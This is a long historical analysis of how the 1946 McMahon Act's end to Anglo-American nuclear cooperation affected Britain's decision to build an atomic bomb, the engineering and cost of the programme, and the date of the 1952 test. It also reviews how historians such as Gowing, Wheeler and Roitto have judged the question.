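Britain's decision to keep its bomb after American sharing resumed in 1958 is weaker evidence about what it would have done in 1946. By 1958 Britain already had a stockpile, bombers and trained staff, so keeping the bomb was far cheaper than starting from nothing. The amended McMahon Act also allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on atomic weapons, a condition Britain met because it had built a bomb. British possession of the bomb therefore helped to bring about American sharing,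 which makes it harder to infer from 1958 how sharing would have affected Britain's decision to build one.

### What Britain would trade

In these episodes Britain was most willing to compromise on production. It gave up large plants in 1943, considered letting American factories make its bombs in 1949, and adopted American designs after 1958. Each time it received something in return that it could not easily have obtained alone. This behaviour fits the motives ministers gave in 1946 and 1947, since neither deterring the Soviet Union nor insuring against American withdrawal strictly required bombs made in Britain.

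Britain was much less flexible about possession. In November 1949 it asked for bombs in British hands even assuming full military cooperation among the three countries. If TIME's report is right, it later accepted storage in Britain, which might have meant either British possession or a larger American stockpile on British soil. Attlee's government would probably have accepted British possession for several years. It is hard to imagine it accepting an American stockpile for long, given how hard Britain pressed for consultation after 1950.

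American policy never gave Britain the control it wanted. In 1943, before they had a bomb, the Americans gave Britain a right of consent over its use, but they removed that right in 1948, after they had built one. Any later American offer left the decision with Washington or tied it to common plans. A British prime minister who wanted to be able to act alone therefore needed British bombs or American bombs with no conditions attached. By 1949, no American government could have got such a transfer through Congress.

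The 1949 talks also suggest that removing the McMahon Act could have delayed the British bomb. The administration wanted to share, but the Act made this harder. Had Truman been free to make a firm offer on his own authority that autumn, Penney and his best staff might have moved to American laboratories, and Britain might have put off making its own bombs for at least three years. The Monte Bello test would then probably not have taken place in October 1952, though Britain would have had access to some American bombs sooner. This assumes that ministers in London would have accepted the terms and that the Americans could have offered enough over control.

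The Soviet test makes it difficult to apply this result to 1946. It came after the Americans decided to negotiate but before the talks began. It made a quick supply of American bombs more attractive to Britain, because the threat that the Chiefs of Staff had expected in the 1950s was already appearing. It also weakened the American case for secrecy, since the Soviet Union, the main state the Americans were keeping the secret from, now had a bomb. Attlee's ministers faced neither the same danger nor the same offer in 1946.

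The money and work that Britain had already put into its programme, however, made it harder to give up. By November 1949 two piles were nearly built, and even the American visitors thought it would be wasteful to stop work on them. When GEN 75 approved the first pile in December 1945, construction had not started and no large staff depended on the programme. A firm offer of American bombs might therefore have had more effect then than in 1949.

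But Washington had little reason to make such an offer in 1945. The Americans proposed exchanging bombs for plutonium in 1949 because Britain had piles that would soon produce plutonium, a claim on uranium that the American programme needed, and scientists able to design a weapon. Truman's officials believed they could not stop the British programme, so they wanted to limit it. The United States would not have offered Britain a good reason to curtail its programme before that programme had started.

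## Engineering and cost: what the cutoff did to date and design

By the time the Americans offered those terms in 1949, British engineers had been working without American plant drawings for more than three years. They knew a great deal about the bomb but much less about the factories needed to supply it. The cutoff could have delayed the bomb by making them solve problems the Americans had already solved, or led them to different solutions. It is harder to see how it could have sped up the bomb, except by making ministers more willing to pay for it.

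### What British scientists brought home

Penney began assembling a bomb team in June 1947. One of his first tasks was to describe how the American plutonium bomb worked and list what his staff would have to develop or investigate to copy it. He finished on 1 July. According to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, his description was about as detailed as the one Fuchs had given the Soviet Union.

The British at Los Alamos had not worked on polonium, the radioactive element that helps to start the chain reaction, and knew little about its chemistry. Penney's team also had to develop its own version of the American detonators, which needed to fire almost simultaneously.

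A second group of scientists came from the wartime laboratory in Montreal, whose staff had designed the NRX research pile at Chalk River. Its British members also designed BEPO, an experimental pile that started at Harwell in July 1948. But the Americans had kept British scientists out of their plutonium works, so nobody in Britain had experience of a large production pile or a plutonium extraction plant. Gowing's *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme* (1974), a set of extracts from her official history, reports that Christopher Hinton, the engineer who had to build both, "knew nothing at all about atomic energy" when the government approached him at the end of 1945.

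### Building the piles

GEN 75 approved a pile in December 1945, but construction at Windscale did not begin until September 1947 and the first pile did not start until October 1950. Portal had hoped to go faster. The schedule he gave the Commonwealth prime ministers in May 1946 implied that Britain would have enough uranium metal to fuel a pile by about the end of 1948. Springfields made its first metal in October 1948, some ten months late and two years before the pile started.

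The engineers lost some of this time deciding how to cool the pile. They first assumed they would use water, as the Americans did at Hanford. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the American programme used air cooling for the pilot plant and water for the full-scale works. Water absorbs neutrons, so if the supply fails, the reaction in this kind of pile speeds up and the fuel may melt. The Americans had dealt with this danger by building in a remote place. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The story of the Windscale Piles*, Britain had no site large enough to give the same protection.

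By April 1947 Hinton had persuaded Portal to cool the pile with gas. Helium was the first choice, but most of it came from the United States, which under the McMahon Act would not supply it for weapons work, so the engineers chose air. But British geography had already ruled out a copy of Hanford, so American drawings would have been less useful than Attlee's appeals to Truman implied, unless Britain had been willing to build in the far north of Scotland.

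American advice could still be valuable. Neutrons distort the graphite blocks that make up most of a graphite pile, and this distortion, the Wigner effect, had almost closed the Hanford piles. In 1948, after the modus vivendi had allowed limited exchanges again, the American reactor designer Walter Zinn visited Britain and explained what his colleagues had learned about it. The British redid their calculations and changed the layout of the blocks, which workers were already machining. Without the visit, they might have discovered the mistake only after the pile was running.

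The designers miscalculated the Windscale piles' output, so the piles produced less plutonium than expected. In 1952 the operators noticed unexplained temperature rises in both piles. World Nuclear News' *UKAEA works on Windscale* traces these to energy trapped in the graphite, which the operators learned to release by gradually heating the core, without fully understanding the process. The first pile caught fire in October 1957, and both then shut for good. With fuller American help, the British might have had earlier warning, but the Americans had no large air-cooled production piles of their own to learn from.

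### Extracting the plutonium

Hinton worried most about the chemical plant that would separate plutonium from the used fuel. The wartime American method left the uranium difficult to recover. The Montreal chemists had been working on another process, in which a solvent draws the plutonium out of the dissolved fuel. At the end of 1946 the British authorities asked Robert Spence's team in Canada to turn this into a factory process by the following September.

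Spence had twelve chemists and chemical engineers, five assistants and four used fuel rods from an American pile. His team extracted 20 milligrams of plutonium from the rods, about enough to cover a pinhead, and used it to work out the figures for an industrial plant. They finished on time, and Hinton went over the report with them in Canada in the autumn of 1947. The plant would run continuously, so an error in one part could stop all of it, and the engineers believed that radiation would make it impossible to go in for repairs.

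The Chalk River pilot plant, meant to test the process, ran a year late. By the summer of 1949, Gowing writes, the research was six to twelve months behind Hinton's schedule, and he feared he would miss his target of producing plutonium by the end of March 1952. Portal told him that "even a million" pounds would be well spent on wide safety margins, which convinced Hinton that Portal had not understood the problem. On the morning of a crisis meeting in June, news arrived that the pilot plant's first run with radioactive fuel had gone well.

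Hinton's crisis is the clearest case of the cutoff delaying the British. The Americans had been separating plutonium on a large scale since the war and could have answered many questions about how it behaved. Some of the delay, however, arose because NRX was late in supplying used fuel and Harwell had no laboratory fit to handle much plutonium until part of one opened in 1949.

### What set the date of the test

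The table sets the production of material beside the work on the weapon.

| Year | Plutonium | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Hinton opens the Risley headquarters in February | Penney is away at the Bikini tests from March to October |
| 1947 | Construction starts at Windscale in September | Penney learns of the January decision in May and describes the American bomb by July |
| 1948 | Springfields makes its first uranium metal in October | Penney's estimate of the staff he needs rises from 220 to nearly 500 |
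| 1949 | The pilot separation plant runs in June | Britain asks in November to use an American test site |
| 1950 | The first pile starts in October | The weapon staff take over Aldermaston in April; planners fix the test for October 1952 |
| 1951 | The separation plant is complete in April and the second pile starts in June | In December Harwell makes plutonium metal from Canadian material |
| 1952 | Windscale makes its first plutonium metal on 31 March | The explosive charges arrive, and the test takes place on 3 October |

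Plutonium was the slowest part of the programme. Windscale made its first plutonium metal almost five years after Penney had a written description of the bomb and seventeen months after the first pile started. The operators had to leave uranium in the pile for months, then store it under water for 150 days while the most intense radioactivity died away. The chemical plant then took only 35 days to get from its first radioactive fuel to its first plutonium metal, which was too impure for a bomb.

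Windscale barely met the deadline of 1 August 1952 for the core of the test bomb. Penney's designers helped by cutting the plutonium required to 15 percent less than planned. Nuclear Weapon Archive, however, reports that Windscale fell slightly short and that the core included some Canadian plutonium. The official history's passages on Canada's contribution mainly cover its earlier use in learning how to make and shape the metal. The metallurgists could not be sure that their chosen alloy would work until Harwell made its first piece from Canadian material at the end of 1951.

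An earlier decision by GEN 163 would have gained Britain very little, because the test had to wait for the pile and work on the pile did not depend on the decision. No one hurried to act on the decision either, and Penney did not hear of it for four months.

A much later decision could have made more difference, because the rest of the weapon was not finished when the plutonium arrived. In December 1951 workers cast the uranium shells that would surround the core. The first high-explosive charges came in 1952, and the polonium plant at Windscale began working only that June. Some of these parts may have been late because nobody needed them sooner, since the planners had been working towards October 1952 for two years. The project could probably have made up a six-month delay in the decision, but probably not the two-year delay that ministers might have allowed themselves if they had been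 waiting for an American offer.

The cutoff also affected where Britain tested the bomb. An American site would have been cheapest, but the United States was slow to reply officially to Britain's request of November 1949. Penney and his Canadian colleagues investigated seven sites in Canada. They liked one near Churchill, on Hudson Bay, but the sea there was too shallow for the shipborne explosion the British wanted to study. In September 1950 the Chiefs of Staff recommended the Monte Bello islands.

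### Money, people and materials

Between 1946 and 1953 Hinton's organisation at Risley spent £72 million, Harwell almost £27 million and the weapons establishment more than £9.5 million. The total of about £108 million was slightly more than a sixth of the 1948 defence budget, a comparison made in a UK Defence Journal opinion article. But that total covers about seven years, so the programme's average annual cost was between 2 and 3 percent of the 1948 budget.

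The factories that made the bomb's material cost far more than the bomb itself. Risley's share of the spending was more than seven times that of the weapons establishment, so American plant drawings would have saved Britain more money than bomb designs. Britain would have needed its own factories even with full exchange, so exclusion caused only part of this cost. There is no reliable figure for what Britain spent finding out what the Americans already knew, but the cost of a few mistakes is known. At Springfields, for example, engineers chose an untried process for making uranium gas for enrichment and had to redesign the plant at a cost of £250,000.

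Skilled people were harder to find than money. Penney could staff his project only by taking scientists and engineers from other defence work, some of which stopped as a result. When the weapons group separated from the rest of armament research, the two sides fought over about 30 key specialists, several of whom were also wanted for guided missiles. Penney kept 25 of them. Scientists in Montreal were so suspicious of government service that many joined Harwell only because Cockcroft was to run it. Ordinary materials were also short. In early 1947 British factories were stopping work for lack of coal, and Penney's metallurgists later struggled to get machine tools and moulds.

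Britain would have been short of welders and steel whatever Congress did, which limits how much time American information could have saved.

### Uranium as a bargaining asset

Uranium was the one part of the project where Britain had something the Americans wanted. By the end of the war the two governments' joint buying agency controlled 97 percent of the known supply, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Under the interim arrangement of 1946, the United States kept what had arrived up to March and the two countries divided later deliveries equally.

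The financial terms favoured Britain. In a paper that the State Department later published, the British members of the Combined Policy Committee proposed that each government pay for the ore it received, instead of splitting the cost equally. The committee adopted this in July 1946 and backdated it to Japan's defeat. The Americans had taken all the early ore, so they had to reimburse Britain, which was very short of dollars.

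By the end of 1946 Britain had received 1,350 long tons of uranium ore, and another 500 lay at Springfields for the joint agency. A further 1,400 arrived in 1947. The McMahon Act contributed to this because it barred ore from leaving the United States once it was there, so it made sense to store the undivided stock in Britain. The Act, which also shut Britain out of American plants, thus helped build up a large stock of uranium in Britain that the Americans then needed.

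In *British Plutonium Production*, a 1948 memorandum to the secretary of defense, Bush confirmed that the Americans had reopened talks the year before because of the uranium shortage.

Under the modus vivendi, Britain let the United States take all the Congo ore of 1948 and 1949. According to minutes published by the U.S. State Department, if the American reserve fell below a year's minimum needs, the joint agency would also earmark an equivalent amount of ore in Britain for the United States, and if the reserve fell below seven months' needs, the agency would send an emergency shipment. In return, Britain got a limited exchange of information, in nine areas by Arneson's count.

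Britain also kept enough uranium for its own bomb. Bush pointed out that the estimates behind the ore allocation had listed two British air-cooled piles "for the production of plutonium". American officials therefore agreed to leave Britain the fuel for those piles, although the McMahon Act forbade them to explain how to build one. The uranium supply limited the size of the programme, leading Britain to cancel a third pile in 1949, but it did not determine the date of the test.

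### "Think for ourselves"

Leonard Owen, Hinton's colleague at Risley, said after the 1952 test that the McMahon Act was probably one of the best things that had happened, because it "made us work and think for ourselves along independent lines". Owen was an engineer looking back on a success, though the UK Defence Journal quotes his remark as a verdict on the programme.

The separation plant is the best evidence for his view. It ran for twelve years, exceeded its production targets, and recovered uranium that the early American method wasted. But the Montreal team, under the French chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, had chosen the plant's process, solvent extraction, during the war because it seemed more promising. The British therefore had the idea before the cutoff, which forced them to finish the process themselves.

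Penney's bomb also improved on the American original by leaving a gap between the core and the surrounding uranium, which made the implosion more effective. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the service version was very similar to an American bomb of 1949, so the British were still roughly four years behind. The piles are the strongest evidence against Owen, because the British miscalculated their output, needed an American visitor to correct the graphite and ended up with a design that nobody built again. Independence gave Britain engineers who understood their own plants, which was useful for its later nuclear power stations, but it was a poor substitute for American help in getting a first bomb quickly.

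### Estimating the test date without the Act

A rough calculation can date the three versions of the counterfactual. In all three, ministers approve the pile in December 1945, Britain has the same money, labour and uranium, and the test follows the first Windscale plutonium by about six months, as it did in 1952.

In the case where Washington refuses to help but no statute forbids cooperation, the calculation assumes that it withholds plant information until early 1948 and then trades somewhat more of it for uranium than it actually did. By then construction at Windscale had begun and the main design choices were fixed, but American answers could still have shortened the trouble over separation or corrected the estimates of the piles' output. Six months looks like a generous upper limit for the time saved, because Hinton met his March 1952 target in the end without those answers. In this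 case the test takes place between April and October 1952.

The full-exchange estimate assumes that American drawings and advisers arrive in the spring of 1946 and that Britain also gets weapon information. British officials expected to lose six to eighteen months without American help. Subtracting that delay from the actual test date gives a test between April 1951 and April 1952.

Two comparisons suggest that this range is reasonable. Hanford delivered its first plutonium little more than four months after its first pile started, while Windscale took seventeen months to produce its first metal. There was therefore time to save, though Hanford had wartime priority and several piles. If a British pile had been ready at the end of 1948, when Portal expected the fuel, and every later step had taken as long as it did, the test would have come around the end of 1950. That date is better treated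 as an outer limit on how early the test could have come, because Britain would have had to build the pile in little more than two years in an economy with widespread shortages.

If the United States had supplied Britain with bombs, the date of a British test would be much harder to estimate. Suppose the two governments had agreed in January 1950 on the terms that TIME reported, with British weapon-making suspended for three years while the piles kept running. Work would have resumed in January 1953. Penney actually took 33 months from January 1950 to reach a test. With plutonium already in stock and staff back from American laboratories, he would have needed less time, but probably at least a year to gather a team and make the parts. That puts the test between January 1954 and October 1955, assuming Britain resumed work as soon as it could. If the arrangement had worked well, ministers might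 have renewed it and never tested a bomb.

| Version | Estimated first British test | Compared with October 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a statute | April to October 1952 | Up to 6 months earlier |
| Full exchange | April 1951 to April 1952 | 6 to 18 months earlier |
| American bombs for Britain, agreed in 1950 | January 1954 to October 1955, or never | 15 to 36 months later, or no test |

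The ranges depend heavily on the June 1946 estimate, whose contributors were guessing at problems they had not yet met. They also had reason to exaggerate, so the true saving may have been nearer six months than eighteen. But they could not have foreseen the miscalculated piles or the year lost on the pilot plant, so the saving may instead have been larger.

### From a test to a usable weapon

The air force received its first atomic bomb, Blue Danube, in November 1953, but few others followed quickly. The plan of December 1945 was for 15 bombs a year, but Taylor (2016), in *August 27, 1956*, puts the output of the two Windscale piles at enough for ten.

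The UK Government's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* records that Windscale delivered 20.3 kilograms of plutonium to the weapons establishment in the financial year 1952–53, 89.9 in the next and 72.9 in the one after. Minus the scrap that Aldermaston sent back, the total was about 172 kilograms by the spring of 1955. The Nagasaki bomb used roughly six kilograms. If British bombs used the same, the whole supply would have made fewer than 30, and some of it went into tests. The same calculation for the spring of 1957 gives a maximum of just over 50, when the Chiefs of Staff had wanted 200. The early records are incomplete, but the missing amounts are too small to close that gap.

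The air force also had no suitable aircraft to carry the bombs. Its main bomber in 1946, the Lincoln, could not reach targets in the Soviet Union, and the first of the new Valiant jets arrived only in February 1955, fifteen months after the first bomb. An American decision to share everything in 1946 might have given Britain its test a year sooner, but without American aircraft as well, the bombs would have stayed in storage for that extra year.

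## How historians have judged the case

The engineering evidence suggests that the cutoff delayed the British bomb by months rather than years. Historians have been more interested in why ministers wanted a bomb at all, and they disagree about how much American policy explains the decision. They also worked from different evidence, because some wrote while the government's files were closed, Margaret Gowing had privileged access to them, and later scholars used the papers that had been released.

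### Who could read what

The first scholars to study the British bomb had no access to the postwar papers. Alfred Goldberg published *The atomic origins of the British nuclear deterrent* and a companion article on the deterrent's military origins in 1964. Richard Rosecrance's *Defence of the Realm* followed in 1968 and Andrew Pierre's *Nuclear Politics* in 1972. Roitto, whose thesis reviews much of this literature, notes that Pierre had limited access to sources and concentrated on strategy. Rosecrance and Pierre could consult Gowing's 1964 history of the war years, but they had little information on Attlee's committees beyond what politicians and officials had made public.

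Gowing's *Independence and Deterrence* (1974) covered the years from 1945 to the first test. The UK Atomic Energy Authority commissioned it and gave her free access to official documents, and her publisher said the public interest had required very few changes or omissions. Readers could not check her work, because most of the files were still classified and she did not identify the ones she used. Roitto thinks she also learned things from interviews and private conversations that nobody can now recover, so her account is hard to replace and parts of it are still difficult to check.

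The government normally released its papers after thirty years, so the files of 1945 to 1947 began to open in the second half of the 1970s. In a 2011 lecture, Peter Hennessy called this "catch-up history". John Simpson published *The Independent Nuclear State* in 1983 and later supervised Wheeler's thesis, which drew on the records of the Cabinet, the Chiefs of Staff and the Ministry of Supply. Wheeler and Ian Clark then used the Chiefs' papers and other confidential records for *The British Origins of Nuclear Strategy 1945-55* (1989).

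The Ministry of Defence had kept back some important papers from these files, and Wheeler could not see the reports of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assessed foreign threats for the government. He admitted that this left his judgements about the Soviet threat somewhat incomplete. This matters because fear of a Soviet bomb was one of the main motives that did not depend on American policy.

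More recent writers have widened the range of evidence. Hennessy published a selection of the Cabinet documents in 2007, and Roitto added parliamentary debates, diplomatic correspondence and newspapers in 2015. In 2017 Matthew Jones published the first volume of a new official history, covering 1945 to 1964.

Many books agree with Gowing, but they provide less independent support for her view than their number suggests. Elisabeth Barker left the atomic dispute with Washington out of her 1983 book on British foreign policy because she thought Gowing had already covered it "brilliantly". Roitto finds that several other historians of the early Cold War also relied on Gowing for British atomic policy.

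### An instinct or a plan

Gowing writes that the decision to make a bomb "emerged" from a body of general assumptions (first volume, p. 184). She sees it as "something fundamentalist and almost instinctive" rather than a response to an immediate military threat. Rosecrance, who did not have the files, had already written that when the war ended there was "absolutely no question" about Britain going on to make a bomb. Wheeler, who quotes them both, says historians widely agreed that the people involved thought the need for a British bomb was too obvious to require much argument.

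If Gowing and Rosecrance are right, the McMahon Act had little to do with Britain's decision to build the bomb. Wheeler points out that if the bomb grew out of wartime experience, it is hard to connect it closely with the circumstances of the late 1940s, which included the Act.

On page 185 Gowing comes closer to saying that American policy forced the decision. She writes that if Britain wanted to be sure of the protection of an atomic deterrent, it had no option but to make its own. *What's the Context?*, written by government historians, ends with this sentence, just after noting that NATO was still more than two years away. Read there, her point is about the lack of an American guarantee rather than the lack of American information.

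In a 1989 article quoted in Roitto's thesis, Gowing put more weight on status, writing that nuclear weapons seemed to be the way for a medium-sized but technically advanced nation to remain a great power. Hennessy also stresses status and describes an "atomic bias" in everything GEN 75 discussed. The British Academy's *Upgrading Britain's nuclear deterrent* quotes a similar remark by Michael Quinlan about governments looking for "a set of rationales to clothe that gut decision". That remark, like his list of motives, mostly concerns keeping the bomb rather than building it, so it supports Gowing only indirectly.

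If ministers acted on instinct, that would explain why they left so few arguments on paper. It would still be unclear how much they would have spent to satisfy that instinct, or whether American bombs would have satisfied it just as well. In the October 1946 argument over the enrichment plant, at least two senior ministers were ready to set a limit on spending.

Wheeler disagrees with Gowing mainly about the Chiefs of Staff. Gowing recognised that they had worked out a basic theory of deterrence early on, but credited them with little influence over the programme. A.J.R. Groom, also writing in 1974, went further, arguing that the British did not think seriously about nuclear strategy until they were well on the way to having a usable nuclear force. Emanuel Shinwell, the minister of defence in 1950, seemed to confirm this when he told the Commons in 1955 that Attlee's government had never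 regarded the bomb as a deterrent.

Wheeler answers that Shinwell was not a member of GEN 75 and was in a poor position to know. The Chiefs of Staff recommended the bomb for its deterrent effect in October 1945, which contradicts Shinwell. Clark and Wheeler later argued in their book that British thinking about deterrence was distinctive and made its own contribution to early nuclear theory.

The released files support Wheeler's account of what the Chiefs thought, but they are weaker evidence that the Chiefs persuaded anybody. Wheeler concludes that ministers found the Chiefs' strategic arguments less attractive than political ones, so his view is closer to Gowing's than it first appears. *Physics and Metaphysics of Deterrence* (1994), a US Naval War College study, finds that Britain pursued its deterrent with "purposeful dedication". This need not contradict Gowing either, since a government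 can pursue a policy purposefully without having examined the assumption behind it.

John Baylis, in *Ambiguity and Deterrence* (1995), divided the literature into writers who emphasised prestige and political influence, such as Gowing and Groom, and those who emphasised strategy, such as Clark and Wheeler. He thought wanting prestige did not stop ministers from thinking strategically, and that the work of 1945 to 1947 went ahead with "deterrence in mind".

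The long argument over whether Britain wanted the bomb for prestige or strategy has only a limited bearing on the McMahon Act, because a government with either motive would have wanted one whatever Congress did. The Act matters more if ministers wanted the bomb as a way of dealing with the United States. Christopher Coker claimed in 1987 that Attlee's government went ahead "purely to justify Britain's status as a Great Power". Wheeler accepted that status was important but thought the political case for the bomb was mainly about relations with Washington.

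### The case that the cutoff was decisive

The best case that the McMahon Act was decisive starts with Wheeler's account of the GEN 163 meeting. He writes that Bevin's argument "had everything to do with relations with the United States", and he presents the Act as the background to it. He also believes that Attlee and Bevin's greatest fear was an American return to isolationism, and that they wanted a bomb to influence American strategy. When the Act cut off cooperation, Britain lost the partnership that had given it some influence during the war, and it could regain that influence only by having something the Americans would have to take seriously.

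The minutes of the October 1946 meeting on the enrichment plant, which Hennessy quotes in his lecture, give this argument some support from the time. They record the view that Britain's prestige and "our chances of securing American co-operation" would suffer if it did not make full use of a discovery in which it had played a leading part. The January minutes contain no evidence as good as this that some people at the meeting hoped the programme would restore American cooperation, a hope they could have had only because cooperation had stopped.

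But the same minute puts prestige ahead of cooperation, and includes the argument that Britain must not fall behind in a field so important to industry as well as defence. Bevin's remark that he would want the plant even if Britain had American information is also evidence that winning back cooperation was not the main purpose.

Wheeler's own chronology also makes it hard to see the McMahon Act as decisive. He thinks Churchill's government had settled on a British bomb in principle during the war, and he calls the need to put Penney's work on a formal footing the "immediate trigger" of the January decision. His account of ministers' motives rests heavily on one sentence of Bevin's and on what Attlee told his biographer decades later. Both men may well have wanted influence in Washington, but they would have had reason to want it even with a full exchange of nuclear information, because the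 United States could still have started a war without consulting Britain.

In his 2011 lecture, Hennessy describes almost the opposite effect. He calls the October meeting the moment when Britain might have decided not to become a nuclear power, because the project looked too expensive for a country recovering from war once Congress had ended collaboration. On this reading, the McMahon Act came close to preventing a British bomb by leaving Britain to pay for everything itself. Hennessy overstates what was at risk, since ministers were discussing only the enrichment plant. But he is right that exclusion made the programme harder to afford as well as more desirable, so Bevin's resentment was only part of the Act's effect.

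Septimus Paul, in *Nuclear Rivals* (2000), went further than Wheeler in blaming Washington. He saw Britain and the United States as rivals and suggested that the Americans created many of the difficulties on purpose. Roitto finds the idea tempting but thinks Paul chose sources to fit it and read too much into some of them, and other reviewers said he used too little British material. If Paul is right, the statute matters less, because an administration that was deliberately holding Britain back would have continued to do so if the McMahon bill had failed, and British ministers would have faced much the same situation in January 1947.

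### The case that it made little difference

Roitto makes the fullest case that the McMahon Act did not cause Britain to build its own bomb. He thinks it is a myth that Britain first approved a bomb in 1947, and concludes that the government launched its domestic project in 1945 and 1946 with a bomb as the goal. In his account, Attlee came into office hoping to share atomic knowledge, put it under international control or even ban the bomb. He was then briefed by officials who had worked on the project under Churchill and wanted to continue the secret partnership, in which Britain had already invested heavily. Attlee came to see an atomic bomb as perhaps the best way to preserve Britain's position.

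According to Roitto, this meant pursuing a British bomb either with American cooperation or alone. If that is right, the McMahon Act's cutoff explains why Britain worked alone, with Penney having to reconstruct the American weapon in Kent and Hinton having to learn about reactors from scratch, but not why Britain was building a bomb.

One objection is that a government can launch a project and then abandon it. Roitto's study ends in the autumn of 1946, before GEN 163 met and before the Americans had offered to trade bombs for British restraint, so it cannot show whether the commitment of 1945 would have survived a better offer. Rosecrance's "absolutely no question" is open to the same objection, and he wrote without the Cabinet papers, which show ministers raising questions about cost, the number of piles and approaching Truman again.

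Hennessy gives a more general warning in the British Academy volume of Cabinet documents, borrowed from the French thinker Raymond Aron, that historians should credit people in the past with as much uncertainty about the future as we feel about our own. Attlee did not know in 1946 that the Americans would keep refusing, that the pile would work or that the Soviet Union would test a bomb in 1949. Anyone who argues that he was bound to build a British bomb has to consider what he would have done if some of those things had turned out differently.

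Roitto also thinks American policy mattered. He argues that British atomic policy changed within fourteen months from open and internationalist to secret and hard-headed, and that the Americans contributed to this by using their atomic lead to improve their position against Britain as well as the Soviet Union. His claim is about diplomacy and Labour's hopes for the United Nations. The Americans could have ended those hopes without giving Britain its reason for wanting a bomb.

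He also partly blames the British Parliament for the end of the partnership, because MPs' questions limited what Attlee could do in secret. That part of his argument is weaker. MPs certainly made the government uncomfortable, but the Americans had their own reasons for refusing, and Attlee's messages to Truman in the spring of 1946 asked for as much as any British government could have wanted.

### Was a British bomb inevitable?

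Graham Farmelo's *Churchill's Bomb* (2013) reopened the question of whether Britain had to have a bomb at all. Reviewing it in the London Review of Books, the historian of science Steven Shapin described Farmelo's explanations as "massively contingent" because they depend on particular people and how they got on, especially Churchill, Roosevelt and Churchill's scientific adviser Lindemann (later Lord Cherwell). By Shapin's account, Farmelo counts among Britain's failures the lack of an open political debate about whether to develop nuclear weapons, a debate that "could easily have resulted in a Britain without the Bomb".

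There was no such debate. The government did not tell Parliament about the decision of January 1947 until May 1948, and even the full Cabinet had no chance to discuss it. Secrecy therefore removed some occasions on which the programme might have failed.

Gowing and Roitto's disagreement about Parliament bears on whether a debate would have stopped the bomb. Gowing wrote that the Commons never held a debate devoted to atomic energy under the Labour government. Roitto counted at least 150 occasions in 1945 and 1946 when members of the two Houses raised the subject. He concedes that few were full debates, but one was the second reading of the British Atomic Energy Bill on 8 October 1946, which takes up more than fifty columns of Hansard.

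MPs debating the bill showed little desire to stop the development of atomic energy. Attlee told the House that developing it in Britain was "a prime responsibility of the Government". James Ranger, a Labour member, objected that the plans went against the declaration Attlee had signed in Washington the previous November. Attlee had already written to Churchill to make sure the opposition would let the bill through. MPs were discussing atomic energy in general, and nobody had asked them to approve a weapon.

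Roitto found that, over the year as a whole, many MPs and peers wanted the United Nations to control atomic energy, and some thought Britain was following the United States too closely. Members of the second group might have opposed a British bomb as a step towards the next war, or supported one as a way to be independent of Washington. MPs and peers also repeatedly raised Britain's vulnerability to atomic attack, which was the Chiefs' main argument for having the weapon.

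A full debate in 1947 would probably have split the Labour Party without defeating the government, because Attlee had a large majority and Churchill, who led the opposition, had already told the Commons that Britain should make atomic bombs. An open argument about money might have done more damage, since it could have brought Dalton and Cripps back into the discussion at a time when factories were closing for lack of coal. Britain could have lost the enrichment plant, and the pile might have been delayed. Shapin himself writes that it took "no very vigorous persuasion" to get the Labour government to proceed, which makes it harder to believe that a debate could easily have ended the programme.

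Attlee's doubts are another reason to think the outcome was open. Alan Bullock, Bevin's biographer, found it odd that the prime minister attacked the Chiefs' atomic strategy on 5 January 1947 but raised no objection to the bomb three days later. Wheeler argues that Attlee objected to how the Chiefs planned to threaten the Soviet Union, not to Britain having the weapon. This fits well with Attlee's assumption in August 1945 that the answer to an atomic attack was retaliation in kind. It also suggests that the programme did not depend on agreement about strategy, which makes it harder to argue that any one reason was essential.

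Farmelo's other turning point came much earlier, on 11 October 1941, when Roosevelt suggested that the British and American projects might be "co-ordinated or even jointly conducted". Churchill took about two months to send a noncommittal reply. Shapin writes that a quick, positive answer would probably have given Britain a full partnership and made it one of two nuclear powers at the end of the war. In that case the McMahon Act, if Congress had still passed it, would have shut out a country that already had most of what it needed.

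Benjamin Wilson's review of *Churchill's Bomb* in *Physics Today* (2014) doubted that Roosevelt had meant to offer an equal partnership, or that one would have lasted long in the Cold War, especially after Fuchs's exposure. Wilson wrote that American nuclear secrecy was "bound to" come "sooner or later". If so, the Act was only one of several ways in which Britain could have lost American help, and removing it would have changed little. The official American papers support him for 1946, when the administration refused help without a law requiring it to. They support him less well for 1949, when the administration wanted to share and the law stood in its way. Wilson's argument also relies on inevitability as much as Rosecrance's does, though his claim is about the Americans.

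The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, in a letter answering Shapin, called the idea of a wartime British bomb "nonsense". He thought Britain could build one after the war because people like Fuchs had learned how. By that reasoning, the wartime partnership mattered at least as much to the British bomb as the end of the partnership did. Without the wartime exchange, Britain might have wanted a bomb just as much in 1947 but been several years further from having one.

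### Which decision, and what kind of cause

The released files have settled a few of the factual disagreements. The Chiefs of Staff did have a theory of deterrence by late 1945, though Shinwell remembered otherwise. Parliament did discuss atomic energy, though without knowing about the weapon. Wheeler found no evidence for the peace campaigner Phil Braithwaite's claim that Attlee approved the bomb because the Chiefs threatened to resign. He also rejected the American political scientist Samuel Huntington's view that Britain turned to nuclear weapons early because it was short of money. In 1946 lack of money was the main argument against the programme.

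Other factual questions are still open because there is little evidence. Nobody can be sure how close ministers came to rejecting the enrichment plant, since the account depends on Perrin's memory, or how firmly Eisenhower offered American bombs in 1949. New files could help with both, but they would probably not settle the larger dispute. Historians who agree about what happened still disagree about when Britain decided to build a bomb, and the date they choose largely determines whether the McMahon Act could have been a cause.

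| When Britain decided | Who emphasises it | What happened | Could the McMahon Act have contributed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Wheeler | Churchill's government accepted the Maud report | No, it was five years away |
| 1945–46 | Roitto | Ministers approved a research centre and a pile, with a bomb as the goal | No, though a fear of losing American help may have |
| October 1946 | Hennessy | Ministers nearly rejected the enrichment plant | Yes, by raising the cost and by angering Bevin |
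| January 1947 | *What's the Context?* | GEN 163 authorised work on the weapon | Yes, as one of the circumstances ministers considered |

The historians in the table agree more than the dates they give suggest. Wheeler describes the wartime decision as one of principle and details how officials obtained the formal decision. The government historians say that the January meeting formalised what many people had assumed since Hiroshima, which is close to Roitto's view. The historians differ over whether an assumption counts as a decision before somebody has authorised and funded the work.

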